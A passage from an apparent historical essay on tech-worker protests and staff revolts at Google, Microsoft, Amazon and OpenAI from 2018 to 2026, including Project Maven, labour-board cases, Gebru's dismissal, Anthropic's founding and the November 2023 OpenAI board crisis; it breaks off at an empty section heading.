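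In October 2018, a group of Microsoft employees posted an anonymous letter asking the company not to bid on the Pentagon's JEDI contract. They objected that engineers could not tell whether their code would harm people, because the negotiations were secret and Microsoft's ethics body was opaque. The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract* quotes their answer to the argument that a rival would take the work: "we would ask workers at that company to do the same". A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company had already submitted its bid.

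The next dispute concerned Microsoft's contract, worth about $480 million, to adapt HoloLens for soldiers. HoloLens is a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft workers call for end to Pentagon contract* reported that more than 50 employees signed a protest letter on its first day in February 2019. The total later passed 250. Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019) lists their demands that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons, and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that policy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNN that the company was "not going to withhold technology" from the institutions of elected governments, according to Task & Purpose's *'We do not want to become war profiteers'*.

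Microsoft won a much larger production contract in 2021. The headsets made some soldiers feel sick in tests, and in 2025 the programme passed to Anduril, a weapons company. Microsoft lost the programme because of technical problems, not because of the letter.

In a June 2018 letter, Amazon staff objected to police use of Rekognition, the company's face recognition system, and asked Amazon to remove Palantir from its cloud because of Palantir's work for ICE. Amazon kept selling Rekognition and kept Palantir as a customer. That October, its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said big technology companies were making a mistake if they turned their backs on the military. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition in 2020 and extended the pause indefinitely in 2021, though it is unclear what part the letter played.

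### Why Google gave way

The small size of the Maven contract does not by itself explain why Google gave it up. Alphabet took in about $110 billion in 2017, so it could easily do without $15 million. But Microsoft's ICE contract was worth about as much and GitHub's was worth far less, and neither company would give them up. Google's sales team also considered Maven important because they saw it as a way to win JEDI.

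Microsoft and Google differed more in how much existing business a concession would put at risk. In *Technology and the US military* (2018), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed out that the company had worked with the Defense Department for four decades and that the military used its products everywhere, from offices to ships and aircraft. Letting staff veto one military customer would have put that large business in doubt. Google had mostly avoided military work, so its concession gave up only possible future revenue.

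The protests also differed in scale. The 500 Microsoft employees who signed the ICE petition were about 0.4% of the company's staff, compared with about 6% at Google. Google had encouraged employees to argue with managers on internal mailing lists, which helped objectors find each other, and its longtime slogan, "Don't be evil", gave them a standard to hold the company to. They also had rare skills, and the resignations made their threat to leave believable. Google's openness to pressure may explain some of the difference in numbers, since people are more willing to sign when they think someone will listen.

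Google had hidden its contract, so for three months each leak contradicted something managers had told their staff. Smith could defend Microsoft's military business openly because the company had never concealed it. Press attention alone can't explain the different outcomes. Family separation was one of the biggest stories of 2018, and it did not change Microsoft's position.

There is less evidence that Google's executives had moral doubts themselves. In the leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, worried about publicity. She warned that the contract would be "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect the company's "very positive images". Greene had pushed hard for government business, and was still pursuing JEDI when Maven ended. DeepMind and Google Brain were not interested when Cukor approached them, possibly because of some unease about the work, but Manson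 does not give their reasons.

Google probably yielded because so many people it could not easily replace objected to a business it had barely entered. Microsoft had few open objectors and a great deal of military revenue. It also had an easier way to deal with dissent, as Smith told employees who disliked a project that they could ask to move to another team. Such transfers spare people from doing work they object to, but they turn a shared demand into individual requests and leave the contract in place.

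### The case against withdrawing

Many people in government and the industry thought Google had made a serious mistake. C4ISRNET (2018) reported that the revolt surprised Pentagon leaders. Smith made the critics' most general argument when he wrote that elected civilians control the American military, and that the people who defend the country deserve its best technology. On this view, a few thousand engineers should not overrule a policy that voters can change. But a company that turns down a contract doesn't overrule the policy, since the government can hire another company, as it did here.

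Critics also objected to Google's work in China. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior military officer, told the Senate that this work indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, went further that summer, calling Google's conduct "seemingly treasonous". Palantir stood to gain from Google's withdrawal from Maven. Still, the charge of inconsistency was awkward for Google's managers, who had planned a censored search engine for China the same year they gave up a Pentagon contract. The charge was weaker against the staff, many of whom had opposed both projects.

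Smith's second argument was that a company that leaves the market loses its chance to influence how the military uses new technology. Google certainly had little say over what Maven became. But Smith gave no example of a military system that Microsoft had made safer by staying involved, so the benefit of remaining was largely unproven.

Others argued that better software would save lives. In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten Afghan civilians. In a LinkedIn post that Kraus quotes, a member of the Maven team wrote that the ten "would have been alive" if there had been no delay in putting AI on drone video, and blamed Google's resistance. The claim has some merit, because an Air Force review found that the video showed a child near the car two minutes before the strike, and detection software might have detected the child.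 But the worst error was mistaking an aid worker for a militant, which labelling objects on a screen would not have corrected. Other companies had also been doing the work since Google's contract ended, more than two years before the strike.

According to Kraus, early versions of Maven were wrong more than half the time, and the overall effect of such systems on civilian deaths is unclear. Better detection can prevent mistakes, but faster targeting can lead commanders to order more strikes. The protesters seem to have been right that the distinction Google drew between flagging images and using weapons would not last. Manson told Hendrix that the project aimed from the beginning to put AI on drones, and perhaps on missiles. One officer later described approving the software's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who expanded the system's use in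 support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

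## Employers' countermeasures and the first unions, 2018 to 2025

Five months after Google said it would leave Project Maven, its staff held a far larger protest, this time over sexual harassment. Google met some of their demands. Over the next few years, it policed or closed many of the channels they had used to organise and fired several of the most active organisers. Some employees decided they needed a union.

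### The walkout of November 2018

In October 2018 The New York Times revealed that Google had given Andy Rubin, a senior executive, a $90 million exit package after finding a harassment accusation against him credible. Staff began walking out of Google offices in 50 cities at 11:10 a.m. local time on 1 November. The organisers counted more than 20,000 employees and contractors, as Segarra reported in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy* (2018).

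Google conceded fastest on forced arbitration, a rule in its employment contracts that required employees to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A week after the walkout, it dropped the rule for claims of sexual harassment and assault, according to *Google Overhauls Sexual Misconduct Policy After Employee Walkout* (Conger and Wakabayashi, 2018). In February 2019, it made arbitration optional for all full-time employees.

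The organisers got less on their other demands, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) lists alongside Google's responses. They asked for a public report on harassment cases and got an internal one. They also asked that employees be allowed to bring a colleague to any meeting with human resources. Google agreed, but let each person act as a companion only twice a year. It did not respond to their request for data on pay gaps. Contractors had walked out too, but Google left arbitration in place for them and told their employers to run their own complaints procedures.

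Only one demand, for an employee representative on the company's board, would have given staff a say over what Google built. Google never answered it. A few hours' absence by twenty thousand people was enough to win a fairer complaints process, which was a small concession for the company, but not a share of control. The arbitration reform lasted. Some of the organisers went on to campaign against forced arbitration nationally, and in 2022 Congress banned it for sexual harassment claims.

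In April 2019 two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them, as Kowitt reported in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (2019). Google denied it. Both had left by the end of that summer.

### The ethics council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult cases under its new AI principles, such as face recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, who were to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

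On 1 April a group of Google employees published a petition to remove James from the council, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. They wrote, in a passage reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that by choosing her Google showed that its ethics "values proximity to power over the wellbeing of trans people". *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) counts 2,556 signers from Google, and more than 300 people outside the company also signed. Another council member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already declined to serve. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

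Whittaker welcomed the decision as a defeat for "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry", in a statement that Common Dreams (2019) printed. Ethics-washing is a show of ethics, often put on to avoid regulation. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its work on Maven, objected to such boards more generally. She told O'Brien and Lerman, for *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, that a company seems to be "doing it for the press of it all" when it sets up an oversight body with no authority to restrain it. On this reading, the staff removed an unfit member from a body that had no power to restrain the company.

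Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had agreed to serve on the council, thought the protest had done harm. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), she wrote that the council was going to spend a full day of its first meeting looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on face recognition. Google had picked people who would speak bluntly and who knew things its own staff did not. She believed that without the council everyone would be less safe, including the minorities in whose name the petitioners acted.

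Bryson is probably right that something was lost, though not much. She agreed that the council was never meant to control Google, and Google had already said in December 2018 that it would hold off selling general-purpose face recognition. The petitioners had asked only for James to be removed. Google's managers chose to shut the council instead of replacing her, so they share responsibility for the result. They promised to find other ways of getting outside advice, but Google does not appear to have announced a comparable council since. If the episode affected AI safety at all, it removed a weak check and made faster AI development slightly easier, which none of the signers had wanted.

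AI ethics boards can fail without a staff revolt. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) discusses Google's council alongside the ethics board at Axon, a police equipment maker that effectively lost its board in 2022 after three years.

### New rules and outside consultants

In August 2019 Google told employees that "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" disrupted the working day. Axios' *Google curbs politics at work with new guidelines* (2019) reports that the company appointed staff to moderate its internal message board and made managers responsible for handling disruptive discussions. Google did not ban political talk outright. It said employees had asked for clearer rules after a year of growing incivility, and it told Business Insider that its old procedures were inadequate for more than 100,000 full-time staff. Facebook had already introduced similar limits.

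These reasons may have been sincere, but the rules also affected the channels that had made the Maven petition possible. A former employee who resigned over Maven said in 2026 that Google had later shut down many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. The former employee thought the company had learnt from Maven and that organising had become harder as a result (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). That would help explain why later petitions at Google drew fewer names, though layoffs across the industry had also weakened its staff's position.

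As part of Project Vivian, which ran from 2018 to 2020, Google also hired IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers resist unions. Google's director of employment law said the project aimed to engage employees more positively and "convince them that unions suck". A company lawyer suggested finding a respected outsider to publish an article against unions in tech, and the consultants drafted one. Google said it had used the firm only briefly and had decided not to use its materials.

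### The dismissals of 2019 and the labour board

In November 2019 Google fired four engineers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had urged colleagues to oppose work for Customs and Border Protection after finding internal documents that suggested Google wanted the agency's business. Google said the four had repeatedly broken its data security rules, which barred staff from searching for certain documents. The engineers replied that the company had written the rules broadly and enforced them against people it wanted to remove.

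A fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, lost her job the following month. She had written a browser notice for colleagues who visited the consultants' website, saying that they had the right to act together.

The engineers began taking their cases to the National Labor Relations Board on 3 December 2019. A year later the board's lawyers issued a complaint alleging that Google had illegally spied on workers and fired Berland and Spiers (Fortune, 2020). The lawyers at first rejected the claims of the three who had opposed the border work, but reversed that decision after President Biden replaced the board's general counsel. The protection these workers could expect therefore depended partly on who had won the presidential election.

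A trial began in August 2021 and soon turned into a dispute over some 1,500 documents about the anti-union campaign, many of which Google wanted to keep secret as confidential legal advice. An outside reviewer examined 80 of them and accepted Google's claim for only nine, according to Vice. In January 2022 the judge, Paul Bogas, ordered Google to hand over about 180 documents immediately and called its position "to put it charitably, an overreach" (Computer Weekly, 2022).

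Those orders about documents were the most important rulings the engineers got. Berland had settled privately in July 2021. The other four settled in March 2022, along with two colleagues who said Google had unlawfully questioned and disciplined them. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that none of the four got their jobs back and that the documents stayed secret. Spiers said "this is not what worker power looks like", but thought it was about as much as anyone could win through the board.

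The settlement also meant that no judge ruled on the main legal question, which was whether employees have a right to protest against their company's clients. Google's lawyer had argued at the trial that they do not. In 2026 the board's lawyers took a similar view when they decided that Microsoft could fire two protesters.

An employer may accept two years of litigation and an undisclosed payment in order to remove five organisers. Google dismissed workers more readily afterwards, most visibly when it fired about 50 people over sit-ins in 2024.

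### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from training text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She offered to remove her own name if the company told her who had reviewed the paper and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a handover. She also sent colleagues an angry email saying that writing documents about diversity made no difference, which Platformer reprinted in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In early December Google said it had accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru said Google had fired her.

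Nearly 6,000 people, including 2,700 Google employees, signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to Fortune (2021). On 16 December, her team sent managers its own letter, asking Google to offer her a more senior job, apologise, and commit publicly to academic integrity. The researchers wrote that their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests" (quoted in Fortune, 2020).

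Mitchell had been using a script to search her own messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. The company locked her account in January 2021. On 19 February, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, apologised to staff for how the company had handled Gebru's exit. Hours later, Google fired Mitchell for moving files outside the company.

Google tied executives' pay to diversity goals, added staff to work on retention, adopted new procedures for sensitive departures and simplified the process for approving research, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). But Gebru did not return, and Google did not publish its inquiry's findings. Bloomberg (2021) pointed out that Dean also left open whether the ethics team could criticise the technology in Google's own products.

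That question matters for safety because a company's own researchers are often the first to find faults in its systems. Nicholas Carlini, a Google security researcher, had co-written a paper showing that outsiders could make a language model reveal passages from its training data. In February 2021, he told hundreds of colleagues by email that company lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks" in the paper, removed references to Google technology, and cut the finding that a model had leaked copyrighted text. Google said the lawyers had only corrected inaccurate legal terms. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that managers then promised a questionnaire to sort papers by risk, so that most would need no extra vetting.

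This was the gain most closely related to AI safety, but competition soon undermined it. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dean told researchers that Google would share discoveries only after turning them into products.

The protest had more effect outside the company. The organisers of FAccT, a leading conference on AI ethics, suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021, according to VentureBeat. The disputed paper came out anyway, and the attempt to suppress it probably brought it many more readers. Gebru founded an independent research institute in December 2021, and some of her former colleagues joined it. They could now criticise Google freely, but they faced the disadvantage of exit that Hirschman had described, since they could no longer see its unreleased systems or argue with the people building them.

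### A union without recognition

On 4 January 2021 a group of employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America. They gave Gebru's dismissal as one of their reasons. Their aims went beyond pay to include a say for workers over Alphabet's customers and technology. The Information quotes their complaint that "a few wealthy executives define what the company produces".

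The union started with a little over 200 members and had about 1,400 by 2023, less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce. It did not seek company-wide recognition, which would have required majority support, so it could start work at once and admit contractors as well as employees. It could publicise grievances, help members file charges with the labour board, and train organisers. But Alphabet had no duty to negotiate a contract with it, and it had too few members in any one department for a strike to do much damage.

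One union member, a Google engineer who gave only the initial N, told Wang in an interview published as *Beyond the Default* that one or two thousand people out of tens of thousands were "not able to do all that much". Google also answered complaints about pay and remote work so quickly that well-paid engineers saw little reason to pay dues.

N's larger argument was that unions should control what companies make, but had to become strong first. N cited the Rolls-Royce workers in Scotland, members of a strong union, who refused in the 1970s to repair jet engines for Chile's military government. N thought that to build such a union at Google, organisers would have to win over colleagues with no interest in politics, and sometimes keep quiet about divisive causes while they did so. Anyone who joined because of Maven or Gebru might have to wait years before the union could use its strength on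 AI.

The Alphabet Workers Union had its clearest results among contractors. In 2021 it helped Shannon Wait, a data centre worker in South Carolina, return to work after she was suspended following a post about pay and conditions. In 2023 a group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join. Google refused to bargain with them, saying it was not their employer, and they lost their jobs the next year when the contract ended. Contractors in Pittsburgh did better with a different union, the United Steelworkers, winning recognition by a vote in 2019 and a contract in 2021. That contract covered their pay and conditions but not Google's products. No policy on building or selling AI is known to have changed because of the Alphabet Workers Union. Staff at Google DeepMind in London later sought union recognition through the British process instead.

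### The people who label data and rate answers

AI companies also depend on workers with much less job security, who sort violent and abusive material, label examples for models to learn from, and grade chatbots' answers. Their work directly affects safety, because a filter or chatbot trained on hurried judgments will repeat the mistakes in them.

In Nairobi, the outsourcing company Sama employed people to moderate Facebook posts. One of them, Daniel Motaung, tried to organise colleagues in 2019 and lost his job. Sama staff later labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a safety filter for ChatGPT, and took home about $1.30 to $2 an hour. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union.

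By then Sama was giving up content moderation, and Facebook's owner, Meta, had moved the work to another contractor. More than 180 moderators sued, alleging that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that the new contractor had refused to hire them. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it. This was a gain for outsourced workers, who could now take their complaints to the company that ultimately set their work. The lawsuit fits Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's finding that workers who are easy to replace tend to turn to courts. The moderators were asking for fair dismissal, better pay and psychological care, and the ruling did not change how any company trained or tested AI.

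American contract raters came closer to demanding something about safety. Thousands of them graded Google's search results for a few dollars an hour above the federal minimum wage. In January 2023, after a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union, many got a raise to at least $14 an hour. Some then began rating answers from Bard, Google's chatbot. That May one of them, Ed Stackhouse, warned Congress in a letter that raters had so little time to check each answer that Bard could become dangerous. Two weeks later Appen, the contractor that employed him, dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters who had campaigned over their working conditions. The union challenged the dismissals before the labour board.

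Google ended its contract with Appen in early 2024. Raters at another contractor, GlobalLogic, told reporters in 2025 that their deadlines had shortened and that they had to judge answers on subjects they did not understand. GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters that year during a dispute over pay and conditions, and two filed complaints alleging that it had dismissed them for speaking up.

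## The OpenAI staff letter that reinstated Sam Altman, and the earlier departure that founded Anthropic

Google's raters and data labellers had little leverage because their employers could easily replace them. Researchers at OpenAI were hard to replace, and groups of them used that leverage twice in three years. Around the end of 2020, seven people left together and founded Anthropic. In November 2023, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board agreed in less than two days.

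### Seven people leave together

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can reason as people do, for everyone's benefit. By 2020 it had a commercial arm and an investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who led the work on its language model GPT-3, left with his sister Daniela and five colleagues. According to Fortune, they left partly because they thought OpenAI focused too much on commercial products and too little on safety.

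Amodei has since said that he left OpenAI because he lost trust in its leadership, not because of technical disagreements. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports that he had stopped believing in the sincerity of the leaders who made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases.

Rivalry also contributed to the split. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, who traced a long conflict between Amodei and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models, and resented missing out on credit and on important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired.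 To Vima also lists power and credit among the reasons for the split. These motives are compatible with sincere concern about safety, since someone who distrusts a lab's leaders on safety has good reason to want control of its research.

Anthropic's seven founders made no joint demand that OpenAI could have met, so their departure won no concessions. Leaving together gave them a team that already knew how to train a leading model.

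People who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether Anthropic's founding made the field more careful. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. Amodei has said that delaying releases for safety reasons has cost the company several hundred million dollars. He also told Fortune that business customers value trustworthiness, so a careful lab that sells well might push its rivals to compete on it.

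But Anthropic also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, and a company with a smaller lead has less time for testing. OpenAI's leaders reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic sped up the race while holding back its own product. Amodei now describes the rivalry in commercial terms, telling an interviewer quoted by Business Today (2026) that "we'll see who wins in the market". The departure probably produced both a more careful lab and a faster race, and its effect on the race has increased as Anthropic has grown.

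The departure that founded Anthropic also changed OpenAI. Hirschman's warning about exit applies well, because the people who left were senior, respected and unusually worried about safety. When OpenAI's board needed support from senior staff three years later, those people were working for a competitor.

### The board and its reasons

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company that employed the staff and sold the products. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the board. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive, and could remove any other director without warning. After three directors left in 2023, six remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Removing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote.

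Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

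Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, and said that doing so "didn't occur to me". In a section about a safety procedure, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion of the internal board that reviewed products before release. When a lawyer asked whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review, Sutskever said he did not know.

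Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes her saying that Altman had withheld information and was "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the board learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter. That example is weaker than it sounds, since OpenAI's staff had thought of ChatGPT as a minor research preview. Her more serious charge was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not judge how well those processes worked.

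The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which states that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. The lawyers attributed it to a loss of trust between Altman and the board. They found that the directors had acted within their powers, but too quickly and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Only the summary is public, and the committee that commissioned the review belonged to the new board. Still, Bret Taylor, the new chair, acknowledged that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

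The review and Toner's account can be reconciled. The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, not because he was building AI too fast, and a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports cannot oversee the company, including its safety work. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman had told people opposite things and created chaos. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

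### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in San Francisco, the four directors dismissed Altman in a video call and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. At a staff meeting that day, Sutskever denied that the dismissal was a hostile takeover and said that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. He had misjudged how employees would react, and said in his deposition that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

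On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Fortune (2023) cited reports that investors were planning to threaten lawsuits and wanted Microsoft to withhold computing power, and that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company. Farnam Street, which later interviewed Brockman, says they had designed the backup company, "Phoenix", at Altman's house that morning.

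OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her answer was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, because the directors answered to humanity and not to shareholders or staff, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs depended on the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but thought this was definitely not one.

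That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever, who was on a call about it with both Amodeis, could not remember which side had approached the other first. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that he was "very unhappy" about the idea. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

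On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

The staff letter came out on Monday. Its signers called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They demanded that the board appoint two new independent directors, such as Taylor, that all the current directors then resign, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, the signers wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. Microsoft's chief technology officer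 later publicly offered to match their pay.

Early reports put the number of signatories at more than 500. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* counted 738 of about 770 employees by late afternoon Eastern time. The total reached 747, or 97% of the staff, by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), but no one has seriously disputed the scale of the revolt. By comparison, roughly 6% of Google's workforce had signed the Maven letter.

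Sutskever signed the letter and announced that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). In 2026 he said he still thought the concerns about Altman were right but had changed sides to try to save the company. Observer reports that he called this a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. The other three directors still had a majority on the board, now of four, and held out for another day, but they had lost the support of the one director who worked at OpenAI and knew its research.

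The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and Altman's return was public by Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Taylor as chair and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Microsoft also had a say in the new board. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports Nadella's testimony that he and colleagues discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, though Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

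The staff got almost everything they asked for, and no other protest by tech workers had won so large a demand so quickly. The result also lasted. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the review, and was still chief executive in May 2026, when Taylor, still chair, praised him in court.

### Why nearly everyone signed

Money was one reason staff signed the letter. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a company valuation of $86 billion, about three times that of early 2023. An employee whose shares had been worth $300,000 then could have sold them for nearly $900,000. After Altman was dismissed, the sale was "essentially dead", according to a Fortune report summarised by Abrams (2023). It went ahead once he returned.

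The amounts at stake for each person are mostly private, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young safety researcher, had equity worth nearly $1 million when OpenAI fired him in April 2024, shortly before the first of it was due to vest. Senior people had far more. By 2026, Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend, which is plausible because he had just voted to put it at risk.

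Even an employee with no interest in the share sale had reason to sign once enough colleagues had. A contributor to the online discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* explained that OpenAI shares would be worth little if most of its researchers left, so each new signature made staying less attractive for everyone else. The share sale would probably resume if the threat worked, and employees could take jobs at Microsoft if it failed. The letter also said only that signers might resign, so it didn't commit them to leaving.

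Some signers accepted a real risk. Boris Power, the head of applied research, would have lost his visa by resigning, and AIPressRoom quotes him dismissing this as one of the "details".

Many employees were also angry at the board's behavior. It had removed a popular leader without a convincing explanation and then, through Toner, appeared to accept the end of the company. Another contributor to the discussion, who worked in finance, asked, "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?" The directors could not easily have consulted staff beforehand without alerting Altman, but they still published no evidence after he was gone, so staff had to decide whether to support him without seeing any. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had done.

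The letter was not purely the work of rank-and-file staff, either. A Fortune reporter (2023) understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft it, and top executives signed early. The firm badly wanted Altman back at OpenAI because it could not invest in a research group inside Microsoft and might have lost the money it had already put in.

Aschenbrenner is the best-known witness to pressure from colleagues. He agreed that the directors should resign but refused to sign the letter because he thought it did not do enough to ensure that the new board would be independent. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary that summarises his account, reports that he felt pressure to sign. He said that before OpenAI fired him the following spring, it questioned him about his loyalty and what he had done during the crisis. The company said it fired him for leaking information. He said it also told him that he would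 have received only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about poor security.

Toner made a similar claim from the other side of the dispute. She said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and that people had told them the company would be destroyed unless they brought him back. She was defending her own decision, and neither her account nor Aschenbrenner's shows how many people signed against their will. But the letter's design made pressure likely. One outsider in the online discussion compared refusing to sign to joining "a public short list of people who don't like the boss". GitHub employees had stayed anonymous in 2019 because signing a letter might anger their bosses, but at OpenAI the names were public, the managers had signed, and Altman might soon be back in charge, so the risk fell on the few who had not signed.

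We can therefore infer little about employees' views of Altman or of safety from the fact that 97% of them signed the letter. The signatures are still good evidence that OpenAI could not have continued normally without him, and the board did not need to know more than that.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Existing training methods rely on people to judge a model's answers, so they stop working when the answers are too difficult to judge. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Aschenbrenner said this promise had helped recruit many of the team's members.

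By mid-May 2024, at least seven people who worked on safety or were known to worry about it had left OpenAI. Fortune (2024) lists Aschenbrenner, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, along with Sutskever and Leike, who both announced their departures on 14 May. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* records that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the remaining alignment work. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, as Leike had in May.

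Aschenbrenner's account supports the idea that the November crisis broke up the team. He said that personnel changes and new priorities followed the crisis, and that OpenAI did not provide the computing power it had promised. Sutskever, who had been the team's most powerful supporter, had lost his board seat and his good relations with Altman and Brockman.

Other departures had older causes. Fortune (2024) quotes Leike saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". Kokotajlo had hoped the company would invest far more in safety as its models improved, and resigned because it never did. In 2023, he had urged Altman to change course. He also refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which became the subject of a separate campaign. Sutskever said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better,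 and he founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024.

The crisis probably made it harder for those who wanted more caution to win a conflict that was already under way. Before November they could hope the board would take their side, but afterwards the directors most likely to listen had gone.

### Did the letter make AI development faster?

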